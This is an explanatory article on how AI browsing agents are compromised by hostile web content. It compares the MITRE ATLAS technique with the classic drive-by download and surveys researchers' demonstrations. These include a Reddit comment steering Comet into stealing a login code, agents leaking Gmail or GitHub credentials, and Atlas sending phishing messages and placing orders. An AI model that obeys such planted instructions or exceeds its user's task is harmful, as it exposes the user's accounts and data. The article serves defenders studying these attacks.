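# Drive-by compromise of AI agents that browse or scrape the web

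## What drive-by compromise means for an AI agent

A drive-by compromise is an intrusion that starts because someone opened a web page in the normal course of their work. The term first applied to people using browsers, but it now also covers AI agents that use a language model to read web pages for a user and can often click, type or send messages. An attacker who can put text on a page that such an agent will read may be able to use the agent for other purposes, without needing a flaw in the browser.

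An office assistant of this kind might be logged in to its user's mail so that it can draft replies and file quotations. The user asks it to compare three office chair suppliers from their websites and put the prices and delivery times in a table. On one of the sites, somebody has placed a passage among the product descriptions that gives AI systems instructions about the mailbox. The user never sees the passage, but the assistant reads it as part of the comparison she asked for.

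Initial access is the stage of an intrusion in which the attacker first gains a foothold in the target system. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, lists drive-by compromise as a way to gain initial access. Here the foothold is a few sentences in the text the model uses to work out its next step, and the attacker has installed nothing on the user's computer. As long as the model follows those sentences, the attacker can act with the assistant's permissions, which in this case include access to the mailbox.

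### The ATLAS entry and its neighbours

Drive-by compromise is technique AML.T0078 in the ATLAS catalogue. ATLAS defines it as an attacker gaining access to an AI system through a user who visits a website during normal browsing, or through an agent that retrieves information from the web for a user. The website can contain a prompt injection, which is text that a language model treats as an instruction and that changes the model's behaviour. The definition also covers malicious code that has nothing to do with AI, for which it cites technique T1189, *Drive-by Compromise*, in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The usual target of T1189 is the visitor's browser, as in the classic drive-by download.

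MITRE created the ATLAS entry on 16 April 2025 and grades its maturity as "Demonstrated" in the July 2026 release. The grades, introduced in September 2025, indicate how much evidence there is of a technique's use, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The lowest grade, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" is between that and "Realized", which MITRE gives to techniques such as stealing data through an agent's own tools. MITRE was still adding and rewriting other entries as late as 31 July 2026, so anyone relying on the grade should check the current release.

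The entry is also too thin for its subject. Its only linked mitigation is a set of guardrails on retrieval, input and tool actions, which should detect and block instructions embedded in websites. Measures that would limit the damage, such as asking the user to confirm a tool call or suspending automatic tool use while untrusted data is present, are linked to a different entry, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). MITRE lists drive-by compromise under the platform "Enterprise", not "Agentic AI", so a reader who searches the release only for agent techniques will miss it. *Drive-by Compromise* in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, only repeats the definition and links it to no artifacts.

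ATLAS case studies distinguish the arrival of hostile text from the model's compliance with it. In the case study of Claude Code Action, a coding assistant that responds to events on the software platform GitHub, the delivery of malicious GitHub content counts as initial access. If the model follows that content, that counts as execution, a later stage. The same distinction applies to the supplier's page, which may reach the office assistant but achieve nothing because the model ignores the passage and keeps filling in the table.

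Which ATLAS entry applies depends on where the hostile text came from. If the attacker owns the third supplier's website, the case is a straightforward drive-by compromise. If the attacker instead planted a doctored quotation in the company's shared folder, and the assistant finds it while looking for earlier prices, the case falls under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). That entry covers manipulated data in a source that the victim controls or trusts and that the agent reaches through a tool. If the quotation arrived through an inbox or a ticketing system, the case may also fall under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). A fake download button on the supplier's site belongs to AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), which covers deceptive page elements that bait an agent into clicking, navigating or copying code. In the worst case, the agent then runs that code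 on the user's machine.

These boundaries are not sharp. According to the data poisoning entry, content from an adversary-controlled website "may instead" count as drive-by compromise. That leaves unclear how to classify an attacker's review on a legitimate shop's website, a common case in which neither the attacker nor the victim controls the site. AML.T0078 seems to fit better, since its definition requires only that a website contain the injection. Who owns the site matters little to the defender anyway, because the assistant reads the review along with the rest of the page. A hostile page is therefore any page with content meant to redirect an agent, whether the attacker owns the site or wrote only part of the page.

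Many people other than a website's owner can write part of its pages. The attackers in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) are third parties to the website: commenters, reviewers, advertisers, sellers, forum users and people who file issue reports. *IPI-proxy* (2026) adds wiki pages and third-party widgets, and notes that all of these sources of content appear on the domains that companies approve for their agents.

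### From the page to the next action

A browsing agent is a language-model system that opens web pages and can click, type or call tools on a user's behalf. It observes a page, reasons about it, acts, and observes the result in a repeating loop. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes the language model as the planner at the centre of this loop, with other software around it that operates the browser. An instruction on a page has to pass through that software before it can do harm.

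The software first fetches the page from the supplier's server, much as a browser would for a person. At this point the hostile passage is inert, because the system treats it only as a string of characters in a file.

The software next converts the page into a form the model accepts, which is text or, in many systems, images. The choice of form determines where an attacker can hide text. Conversion to plain text strips out the markup, including colour and size, so white lettering on a white background, which no customer would notice, reaches the model as ordinary text. Raw HTML preserves the page's structure, but it also includes comments that a browser never displays. Many agents use the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers build for screen readers, in which every button, link and field has a role and a name. It is compact and convenient for clicking, but a site's author can give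 an element a label that sighted visitors do not see.

A screenshot comes closest to what a person would see, and it mostly leaves out text that is invisible to a person. It doesn't prevent attacks that use visible content. *LoginTrap* (2026), which reviews ways of manipulating web agents, distinguishes injection into a page's text and structure from visual injection, which places hostile content in pop-ups, banners, advertisements or marked regions of the interface. This content can work even in plain view because no person is looking at the screen while the agent is.

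The software then inserts the converted page into the model's context, the material from which the model computes its output. The context already contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) locates the weakness in the agent's accumulated history at step $t$, written $h_t$, which interleaves the user's instruction with whatever the agent has read on the web. The agent cannot reliably treat the first as instruction and the second as data, so directives from both can affect what it does next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the fault to the design of many applications, which combine developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context. A developer can label the page as untrusted, but the label works only if the model follows it.

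Finally, the model produces the next action, such as opening another link, searching the mailbox or adding a row to the table. The surrounding software carries it out with the access the user has granted. Without a further check, it does so no matter which sentence in the context prompted the action. The loop then starts again, usually with the hostile passage still in the context.

This is called indirect prompt injection. The model reads content as data but follows instructions placed in it as if its user had given them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, writing in 2023, with the first systematic account. In direct prompt injection, the hostile instructions come through the user's own channel. *Who Pays the Price?* formally defines a direct attack as one that changes the user's input $x$ into $x'$, and an indirect attack as one that leaves $x$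 unchanged and changes the environment $\mathcal{E}$, here the web, into $\mathcal{E}'$. In the supplier case, the request that reaches the assistant is exactly what the user typed, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) uses notation that shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Let $G_u$ be the user's task, $X_e$ the external content that the agent consults, and $M_a \subset X_e$ the part of that content the attacker controls. The agent cannot complete $G_u$ without reading $X_e$, which includes $M_a$. The attacker has no authority over the agent, yet the attacker's text gains influence over it, which the paper describes as an authority mismatch. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker does not need access to the channel between user and agent, only the ability to place content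 somewhere the agent will look.

*IPI-proxy* goes too far in calling this a class of attack that does not exist in classical software. Database queries and web scripts have long suffered from attacks in which a program mistakes a visitor's input for commands. The difference is in the remedy. A database query has a formal grammar, so a programmer can pass the visitor's input in a slot where the database will never treat it as a command. Natural language has no such slot, and a request in a product description has the same form as one from the user.

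The attack is not certain to succeed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the outcome depends on how the model ranks instructions from different sources and on the signals of authority in the context. But it also notes that an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in a single task, and an attacker might control any of them. The office assistant takes this risk with every page it opens, whereas a user who pastes one article into a chatbot takes it only once.

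### Agents that browse, scrape or operate a computer

Systems that read the web differ in what they can do afterwards. A browsing agent may run its own browser or, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, work as an add-on in the user's browser, typically with access to the accounts she has open there. A scraper fetches pages and passes their content to a model without operating the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counts several scrapers as web agents, including a chatbot's search feature and tools that extract product data from shop listings or watch particular pages for changes. Computer-use agents operate a whole desktop, including the browser, generally through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. ATLAS warns that agents that run locally often have broad permissions to execute commands, read files and manage credentials (AML.T0112.000). An attacker who takes control of such an agent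 effectively gains those permissions.

A scraper can still expose an agent to attack, even though it cannot press a button, because the words on the page reach a model. The danger depends on what that model can do with them. Suppose the office assistant read its three websites through a scraper and kept its access to the mailbox. The fake download button would no longer work, but the hostile passage would still reach a model that can use the mailbox. Now suppose that a separate model reads the pages, has no tools, and can return only a price and a number of days for each supplier. An attacker could then falsify a price or a delivery time, but could do little else.

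### Hijacking and outcome manipulation

The attacker's goal may be very different from the user's request or close to it. Hijacking means making the agent carry out a task that its user did not request. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* treats hijacking as the most powerful of the attacker's goals and gives the example of an agent that signs in to the user's bank account and wires the attacker money. In the supplier case, the assistant might search the mailbox for rival quotations and forward them.

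In outcome manipulation, the agent still carries out the user's task, but the attacker influences the result. The same paper gives the example of a user who wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller whose injected text gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand. The third supplier could similarly include a passage that leads the assistant to rank its chairs first or omit a competitor's discount. Unlike hijacking, this adds no steps to the user's task but passes a wrong value through the existing ones.

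This makes outcome manipulation the harder of the two to notice. The hijacked assistant's log would include a mailbox search, which has no place in a comparison of chairs, while the manipulated assistant's log would include only the three website visits and the table the user asked for. Outcome manipulation can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary sales exaggeration. A supplier that exaggerates how fast it delivers is giving the assistant false information, which buyers have always had to check for themselves. A supplier that directs AI systems to omit its rivals is giving an instruction, but the resulting table can be the same. Requiring approval before the assistant sends mail would keep the rival quotations in the mailbox, but it would not protect the ranking.

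## How it compares with the classic drive-by download

In the classic drive-by download, opening a web page is enough to put malicious software on the visitor's computer. Browser makers and search engines spent more than a decade making this rare, and a company that lets an agent read the web will already have most of their defences in place. Those defences protect the agent's browser but do much less for the agent itself, because hostile text on a page targets the agent rather than the browser or operating system.

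### How the classic attack worked

An early large case, Download.ject, came in June 2004. Attackers broke into web servers running Microsoft's IIS software, including some that hosted financial sites. They used a known flaw whose patch many administrators had not applied. They then made the servers add a short script to every page. When someone opened such a page in Internet Explorer, the script used two flaws in the browser to fetch a program from a server in Russia. That program could record keystrokes or give the attackers a way back into the computer. The attack stopped on 25 June, two days after its discovery, when the Russian server went offline.

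Code that uses a flaw in this way is called an exploit, and criminals soon sold exploits in ready-made kits. The MPack kit appeared in 2006, and Blackhole, which criminals could buy or rent, followed in 2010. Blackhole's control panel showed each victim's country, operating system and browser, and which program the kit had exploited.

Google could study drive-by downloads at scale because it already held copies of most web pages for its search engine. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual chain. The victim opens a landing page, often on an honest site that the attacker has altered. An invisible frame on that page sends the browser to another site, which may pass it on to several more. At some point a script examines the visitor's software. *The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, April 2007) had already described scripts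 that checked the browser, the Java version and the installed patches, then requested matching exploits from a central server. The exploit takes control of the browser, which downloads malware and runs it. In the 2008 study, a malicious page led to eight downloaded programs on average and sixty in the worst case.

One of these chains began at the website of a Dutch radio station, whose only part was to carry a banner from a German advertising company. The company's script sent the browser to an American advertiser, then to two advertisements in the Netherlands, then to a script in Austria and finally to an exploit site, also in Austria.

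The 2007 study lists four ways to put an exploit on someone else's page: breaking into the server, posting as a user, placing an advertisement, and supplying a widget. One such widget, a free visitor counter, worked properly from 2002 until 2006, when it began attacking everyone who opened a page containing it.

### How common it was

The best-known figure from the 2007 study, 10%, is the share of pages Google already suspected that launched drive-by downloads, not the share of all web pages. Google sifted several billion pages with simple rules and opened about 4.5 million suspicious ones in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can watch and reset. About 450,000 of them launched drive-by downloads, and another 700,000 seemed malicious with less certainty.

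Between January and October 2007, Provos and colleagues tested 66.5 million pages, most of them also preselected, and found 3.4 million malicious ones on 181,699 sites. Search results are a better guide to what people encountered. About 1.3% of Google search queries returned at least one malicious page. Of the million addresses that appeared most often in the results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that were malicious at some point in the study.

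These figures don't measure how many visitors were infected. The test machines ran an unpatched version of Internet Explorer, so a visitor with current software could have opened many of the same pages unharmed. The true number of malicious pages was higher, though, because the filter that chose pages for testing caught only about 60% of them. Avoiding disreputable sites gave limited protection. Adult pages were malicious more often than other kinds in a random sample, but most malicious pages were on ordinary sites.

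### The two attacks stage by stage

In both attacks, the attacker waits for the victim to connect, so a firewall that blocks incoming traffic stops neither. The attacks have less in common once the connection is made, as the supplier case shows.

| Stage | Drive-by download | Drive-by compromise of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lure | A search result, advertisement or link brings a person to the page | The user's task brings the agent to the page |
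| Delivery | A script or invisible frame fetches code, often from another server | The page's own content enters the model's context |
| What the attacker exploits | A flaw in the browser or a plug-in | The model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads |
| What runs | A malicious program | The agent's ordinary tools, such as mail search |
| With whose authority | The user's account on the computer, or the whole machine | The accounts and tools the user has given the agent |
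| What the victim sees | Usually nothing, sometimes a slow or crashing computer | A finished task, perhaps with a wrong value in it |
| What evidence remains | New files, processes and system settings | The agent's log, if it keeps one, and the page, if nobody has changed it |

The difference in delivery matters most for sites that publish other people's writing. A forum post could attack a browser only if the forum let its author insert a script or a frame. The 2007 study found bulletin boards that allowed this, which led to thousands of automated posts. A site could prevent such attacks by reducing every post to plain text. But plain text is enough to attack an agent, so a shop that strips all code from its reviews can still deliver a hostile one.

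When malicious pages in the 2007 study found no flaw to exploit, some told the visitor that a video needed a missing "codec", which was really malware. In *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection*, Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2011) counted one site distributing fake antivirus software in January 2007 and 4,230 in September 2010. Such deception was still uncommon, since conventional malware sites made up about 98% of the total, but it worked on fully patched machines because the visitor chose to run the program. An injected instruction is closer to the fake codec than to a browser exploit, because it works by persuading whoever reads it, which a browser update can't prevent.

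Older scanners would miss the attack because it doesn't leave the evidence they look for (see the evidence row). Google's virtual machines opened a page and monitored for new processes, changed files and changed system settings, so they could catch an exploit nobody had seen before. A virtual machine that opened the third supplier's page would record none of these.

### What made browsing safer, and whether it helps an agent

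Use of the Blackhole exploit kit fell sharply after its makers were arrested in late 2013, and exploit kits in general declined from 2017. Better software was one reason, but police also made further arrests, and some criminals switched to malicious office documents and to deceiving users directly. The technical defences still helped a great deal, though some protect AI agents more than others.

**Patching** worked because a flaw is a specific error in specific versions of a program, so an exploit for it was useless once the user had installed the update. Users often had little time to do so. Of the 51 exploits that Rajab and colleagues tracked, the median appeared on the web 20 days after the flaw became public, and several appeared before anyone had announced the flaw. An agent's browser needs the same updates, since a page can carry an exploit as well as an injected instruction.

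The model has no equivalent flaw to repair. It is useful because it follows instructions in text, and training can only make it follow the wrong ones less often. No vendor can guarantee that a given passage will stop working from a particular version onward. However, a company that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, whereas the attackers of 2004 got in through servers whose administrators had not installed a patch.

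**Sandboxing** means running a page's code with so few rights that an exploit cannot, by itself, write files or start programs on the computer. It remains valuable for agents that can run commands. If the fake download button on the supplier's site leads a computer-use agent to run malware, a sandbox around the agent's machine can confine the damage. But it does not protect the mailbox, because the assistant reads mail through a session that the user opened for it, and the sandbox permits a search for rival quotations just as it permits a search for the user's own drafts.

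**The end of plug-ins** removed a large set of targets. Rajab and colleagues observed that almost any browser that supported Flash, Java, PDF or QuickTime had been open to drive-by downloads. Browser makers eventually dropped most of these add-ons or replaced them with built-in viewers. Agents, by contrast, are gaining connections as users link them to mail, calendars and file stores. Disconnecting the mailbox keeps an attacker from reaching the mail but, unlike removing Flash, doesn't close the way in, because the model still reads the page.

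**Blocklists** stop a browser from opening addresses already known to be malicious. According to Google's *Four Years of Web Malware* (2011), its list was producing about 3 million malware warnings a day, for more than 400 million users. Attackers responded by changing addresses faster. In Rajab and colleagues' data, the median life of a domain that distributed malware fell from over a month in 2007–2009 to a week in July 2010 and two hours in October 2010. The last figure probably overstates the change, since the data end on 12 October and domains first seen that month could be observed only briefly.

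Blocklists were better suited to the classic drive-by download than to attacks on agents. Most compromised pages only pointed to an exploit on another server, and a single distribution site could serve more than 21,000 landing sites. Blocking that one site disarmed all of them, much as the loss of one Russian server ended Download.ject. A hostile review contains the whole instruction, so it needs no second server to redirect the agent, and a defender could block it by address only by blocking the shop. Blocklists still help against sites that an attacker owns outright, once somebody has found them.

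**The same-origin policy** stops a page from reading data that belongs to another origin, which is a combination of scheme, host and port. It keeps the supplier's page from reading the user's webmail in another tab, but an agent with access to both can copy text from the webmail to the page.

### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking means showing different content to different visitors. A site can choose what to show based on the visitor's fingerprint, the combination of details it uses to recognise a browser, such as the browser's version, screen size, fonts and network address.

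The makers of drive-by downloads served different content to different visitors, both to choose victims and to hide from investigators. *Rozzle* (Kolbitsch, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) described how web malware tended to depend on the visitor's software environment, which limited every kind of scanner then in use. In one case from the 2007 study, the researchers obtained an exploit once, but later requests from the same network addresses returned an empty file. Some servers did not send malware to Google's addresses. By August 2009, Rajab and colleagues counted more than 200,000 compromised sites a month that drew content from domains known to do this. They attributed part of the rise to their improved detection, and the peak to one large campaign.

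An attacker targeting agents reverses the arrangement, serving the harmless page to people and security scanners and the hostile one only to the agent. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), a paper from the software company JFrog, describes how a server might recognise an agent. Browser automation software often sets a flag that a page can read, and some browser extensions expose files that a page can look for. Agents that run in the cloud connect from data centres, where few people browse, and some companies publish their agents' names and network addresses so that websites can identify them.

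Zychlinski built an internal website that showed people an ordinary page of programming documentation. When the server detected an agent, it sent a different page, with instructions to prove its identity by supplying a secret key stored on the user's machine before reading the documentation. Zychlinski tested the attack on Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it succeeded in all cases.

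This shows that the two parts of the attack work together, but not much more. The paper tests one tool on one site and does not give the number of trials, so "all cases" could mean only a few. Its central claim is that a site can reliably tell agents from people, but it does not report how often the server mistook a person for an agent or missed an agent. The page openly asked for a secret, so Zychlinski did not need subtle wording. The models' compliance is the more worrying half of the result, and it would be just as worrying if everyone could see the page.

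Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) provide some of the missing measurements in *FP-Agent*, although their aim was to help websites detect agents, not to attack the agents. They had seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website, with 1,000 trials per agent. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify each visitor as a person or a specific agent, and scored them by F1, which equals 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both wrong labels and missed cases.

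Identifying agents from browser details alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.9994 from their behaviour. Some agents pasted text or filled a field in one step, while others typed with pauses of a few milliseconds between keys. All of them scrolled in jumps. Even so, a commercial bot detector from Cloudflare caught only one of the seven agents.

These scores may understate or overstate how well an attacker could detect agents. An attacker only needs to tell agents from people, and the browser classifier's errors came from confusing three agents with one another. But it may have separated agents from people so well because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on a few test machines. An agent that works inside its user's normal browser may look much like that user until the first page has loaded and the agent starts to scroll or type. A site that relied on behaviour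 would then have to change the page or wait until the agent loaded another. A scraper never scrolls or types, so the site would have to recognise it from its request alone, which is easy when the request identifies it as a scraper.

Agents don't seem to hide on their own initiative. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the researchers gave web agents a prompt that allowed them to use techniques for bypassing a site's defences, but found no sign that the agents changed their browser identification to avoid detection. Zychlinski recommends randomising such details, but carelessly chosen false details can make an agent easier to identify. The open-source agent Skyvern reports a false time zone and screen size, which helped distinguish it from other agents on the same computer in tests by Wang and colleagues.

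Cloaking of this kind requires control over what the server sends, or at least over a script on the page. The owner of the third supplier's site has that control, but a customer who can only post a plain-text review does not. Cloaking can also mislead someone investigating an incident. If the office assistant does something odd after visiting the supplier, an employee who opens the same address may see an innocent page and wrongly clear it. A copy of what the agent received is the reliable record. Rajab and colleagues dealt with the same problem by making a few extra requests from addresses the attackers did not know and comparing the results. A defender could likewise fetch the page once as the agent and once as an ordinary browser. A difference would justify a closer look, though many honest sites also vary their prices and advertisements by visitor.

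### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser exploit either fits the visitor's software or it does not. The 2007 study describes a script of about twenty lines that could reliably install any program on a machine with the right flaw. An injected instruction may fail on one visit and succeed on the next, with the same model and the same page. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time an agent reads it, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ readings is

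$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred readings succeeds is about 63%. The formula is only a rough guide because real readings are not independent: a model that ignores a passage once will probably ignore it again in a similar task. Still, a low attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent completes the attacker's goal, gives limited reassurance about an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

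Programs from drive-by downloads usually tried to stay on the computer. In the 2008 study, the most common kind of change to the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings, made the malware restart whenever the computer did. Hijacking an agent installs no malware, so antivirus software has nothing to find, and the agent normally goes back to serving its user when the task ends and the hostile text leaves its context. But if an agent with lasting memory saves the passage, or a conclusion drawn from it, the attack can resume in a later task on a different site.

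The damage also varies far more with agents. In 2006 a site called iframemoney.org offered website owners $7 for every 10,000 visitors they exposed to its exploits. It could pay a flat rate because almost any home computer could be used to send spam, show advertisements or steal bank passwords. A hijacked agent's value to an attacker depends on its permissions, which differ from one user to the next.

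## Tracing how a page leads to stolen data or a running command

Whether a hostile page can steal data or run a command depends largely on what the agent reading it can do. The agent's operator can assess this in advance with an exposure inventory, which lists what the agent reads and who can write to those sources, what the agent can reach, and the channels through which it can send data or take actions.

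### The exposure inventory

The first list includes everything that enters the model's context, such as web pages, email and shared documents. Next to each source, the operator notes everyone who can write to it, including reviewers and advertisers.

The second list covers sessions, files, a shell and memory. Sessions are the accounts the agent's browser is logged in to. An agent in its user's everyday browser may reach far more accounts than the user has in mind when asking for a summary. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent with one can usually do anything its user's account can do on that computer. Memory is text the agent keeps from one task to the next.

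Outlets are the easiest to overlook. Sending mail is an obvious outlet, but so is opening a web page, because the browser sends the page's full address to the server, and that address can contain a customer's name or a login code. An agent that can choose which address to open can therefore send data to whoever owns that address, even if its tools are described as read-only.

*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a systematic way to find such routes. Comet is a browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the search company Perplexity. Trail of Bits divided the system into the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. It then examined the tools that carry data between the two, such as those that fetch an address, control the browser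 or search its history.

For the office assistant, the inventory might look like this:

| List | Item | Who can write to it, or what an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | First supplier's site | The supplier and its web agency |
| Reads | Second supplier's site | The supplier, and any customer who posts a review |
| Reads | Third supplier's site | The supplier, and whoever placed the hostile passage |
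| Reads | Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Reads | Shared folder | Colleagues, and outsiders with an editing link |
| Can reach | Mailbox | Find rival quotations, login codes and password-reset links |
| Can reach | Shared folder | Find contracts and earlier prices, or alter them |
| Can reach | Memory | Read notes from earlier tasks, or leave instructions for later ones |
| Outlet | Sending mail | Send anything to anyone |
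| Outlet | Opening a web address | Send data inside the address |
| Outlet | Filling in a contact form | Send data as an enquiry |
| Outlet | Images in the assistant's reply | Send data inside an image's address, if the chat window loads it |

To steal data, an attacker needs one item from each list. Five sources, three kinds of access and four outlets give $5 \times 3 \times 4 = 60$ possible routes. If the operator stops the assistant from sending mail, 45 remain. If she instead disconnects the mailbox while the assistant compares chairs, every list loses an item and $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ remain. The count shows why items on several lists deserve attention first, though it doesn't measure how likely each route is.

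The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". This is a good test for theft but too narrow for fraud and sabotage, which don't require private data to leave. For example, an agent can do damage just by altering a contract in a shared folder. The operator should therefore also mark every action that could cause harm by itself.

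### A conversation leaked through an image

All the cases below are demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports describes a theft from an unwitting user. The next section covers attacks found on live websites. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security software or audits, or a competing browser. Their reports are specific enough for a vendor to check, and several vendors acknowledged the findings or shipped fixes. But the researchers' employers have little reason to publish failed attacks, and none of the reports gives a success rate, so they can show that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

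The earliest case needed no access to any account. In spring 2023, ChatGPT users could add plugins such as WebPilot, which fetched web pages. *ChatGPT Plugins*, by Johann Rehberger of the security blog Embrace The Red, describes what happened when a user had ChatGPT read a hostile page through WebPilot. Text on the page instructed the model to summarise the conversation and put the summary in the address of an image. The chat window loaded images automatically, so it requested that address and sent the summary to the attacker's server. The stolen text included a secret phrase from earlier in the chat.

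This was possible because the chat window could load images from any server, an ability few people would have thought of as a permission. Rehberger reported the problem on 9 April 2023. OpenAI told him that the behavior was a feature and that it planned no changes.

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a partial fix. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the web version of ChatGPT began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before loading it. The iPhone app did not yet have this check. Of 36 test addresses, one for each letter and digit, the check let nine through. Commenting on the post, Willison (2023) found it odd that OpenAI checked each image when it could have blocked all outside images.

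Nine images would be enough to leak a small secret. There are $9^7 \approx 4.8$ million possible sequences of seven requests but only a million six-digit login codes, so seven requests received in order could in principle convey a whole code. In practice a browser may not request the same image twice, and Rehberger had only limited success with leaks of this kind, which he expected to be slow and easier to notice. Still, an outlet that carries little data can be dangerous when the secret is this short.

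### Theft from logged-in accounts

By 2025, browsing agents could also use their users' accounts. In August of that year, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described an attack on Comet that targeted a login code. Both work for Brave, which was building its own browsing agent and so had an interest in a competitor's flaws.

In their demonstration, the user opened a post on the discussion site Reddit and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment hid its instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Without any further input from the user, Comet then

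1. opened her Perplexity account page and noted her email address;
2. had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address;
3. opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, and read the code;
4. posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

With those two items the attacker could take over the Perplexity account. The attack depended on Comet having access to Gmail during a task that had nothing to do with mail. The data left through the user's own Reddit account, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it. Restricting Comet to well-known sites would have done little, since the attack relied on Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail.

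Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but a retest showed it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account a week later. Brave later added that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack.

Perplexity had already paid Trail of Bits to audit Comet in April 2025, before its launch, but Trail of Bits didn't publish the results until February 2026. It built five exploits, each of which started with a request to summarise a page the attacker controlled and sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In most of them, the page directed the agent to an address on the attacker's site, which then redirected the browser to Gmail. The agent treated the mail as more material to process and included it in the next request it sent.

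One exploit worked only because of misspellings that the auditors had made by accident. Once they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent. A tester who tried only the corrected version would have wrongly concluded that the agent could resist the attack.

Such fragility doesn't protect users much, because attackers can test and refine their attacks in advance. The Hacker News reported on a test by the security company Guardio, which intercepted Comet's running commentary on the pages it visited. Guardio kept revising a phishing page based on what the agent flagged as suspicious, and Comet fell for it in under four minutes. A page refined this way could then work on other users of the same agent.

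Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company fix the vulnerabilities before launch. Brave's finding a few months later suggests that Perplexity had blocked specific attacks without fixing the general weakness. Both attacks began with a request for a summary and ended in the user's Gmail session.

LayerX, a browser-security company, tested a wider range of products and published its results in June 2026. It tested Anthropic's extension for Chrome and five browsers: Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue). The user asked the agent to win a puzzle game on a web page. The game rewarded wrong answers, and its last step sent the agent to an address that redirected to a repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in. All six agents copied login credentials from a file there and gave them to the page. LayerX had prepared the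 file for the test, and it was harmless.

LayerX says the game persuaded the agents that ordinary rules no longer applied. That is plausible, but LayerX doesn't report testing the same redirect with an ordinary cover story. Trail of Bits got mail out of Comet through redirects without any game, so the open session may have mattered more than the game. Either way, the agent needed access to GitHub, and the data left through a text box on the attacker's page.

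LayerX sent its reports to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. This account comes only from LayerX. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, also attributed it to the company and said that *Infosecurity Magazine* had contacted the vendors.

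The Hacker News (2026) reported that LayerX wants agents to ask permission before reading from a logged-in account, which LayerX believes would have stopped this attack. It probably would have, since a request to open a work repository makes no sense during a game. The office assistant's user would have less reason to suspect a request to search her mail, because the assistant searches it every day.

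### Messages and purchases in the user's name

An attacker with access to an account can do harm without taking any data from it. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, which Zenity called the best-defended browser of this kind it had tested. Both started with a comment the researchers had placed under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to do something ordinary, such as signing her up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent Atlas to the researchers' website, which presented further steps as part of the sign-up.

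In the first attack, Atlas opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent a phishing message to everyone in the user's contact list. In the second, it filled a shopping basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

Atlas had several layers of protection. Classifiers inspected the page, checked for injected instructions and estimated whether the user wanted to act on a sensitive site. Atlas's prompt also included an instruction to ask before sending a message. Zenity got past all of these, but after days of trying, it could not get past a limit in the program's code that prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button.

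The researchers then had Atlas prompt Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which it did. Rufus was working as designed and could not detect that the agent acting for the customer had been hijacked. An inventory that listed the purchase button but not Rufus would have missed the outlet the attack used. An attacker could use the office assistant in the same way if one of the suppliers had a chatbot that accepted orders.

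Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February, but there is no patch. Zenity also attacked Anthropic's Chrome extension, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. The hostile text arrived in an email. The agent was asked only to summarise recent messages, but it ran a script that copied the inbox. Anthropic received the reports about its extension in December 2025 and January 2026, and they were classified as "informative".

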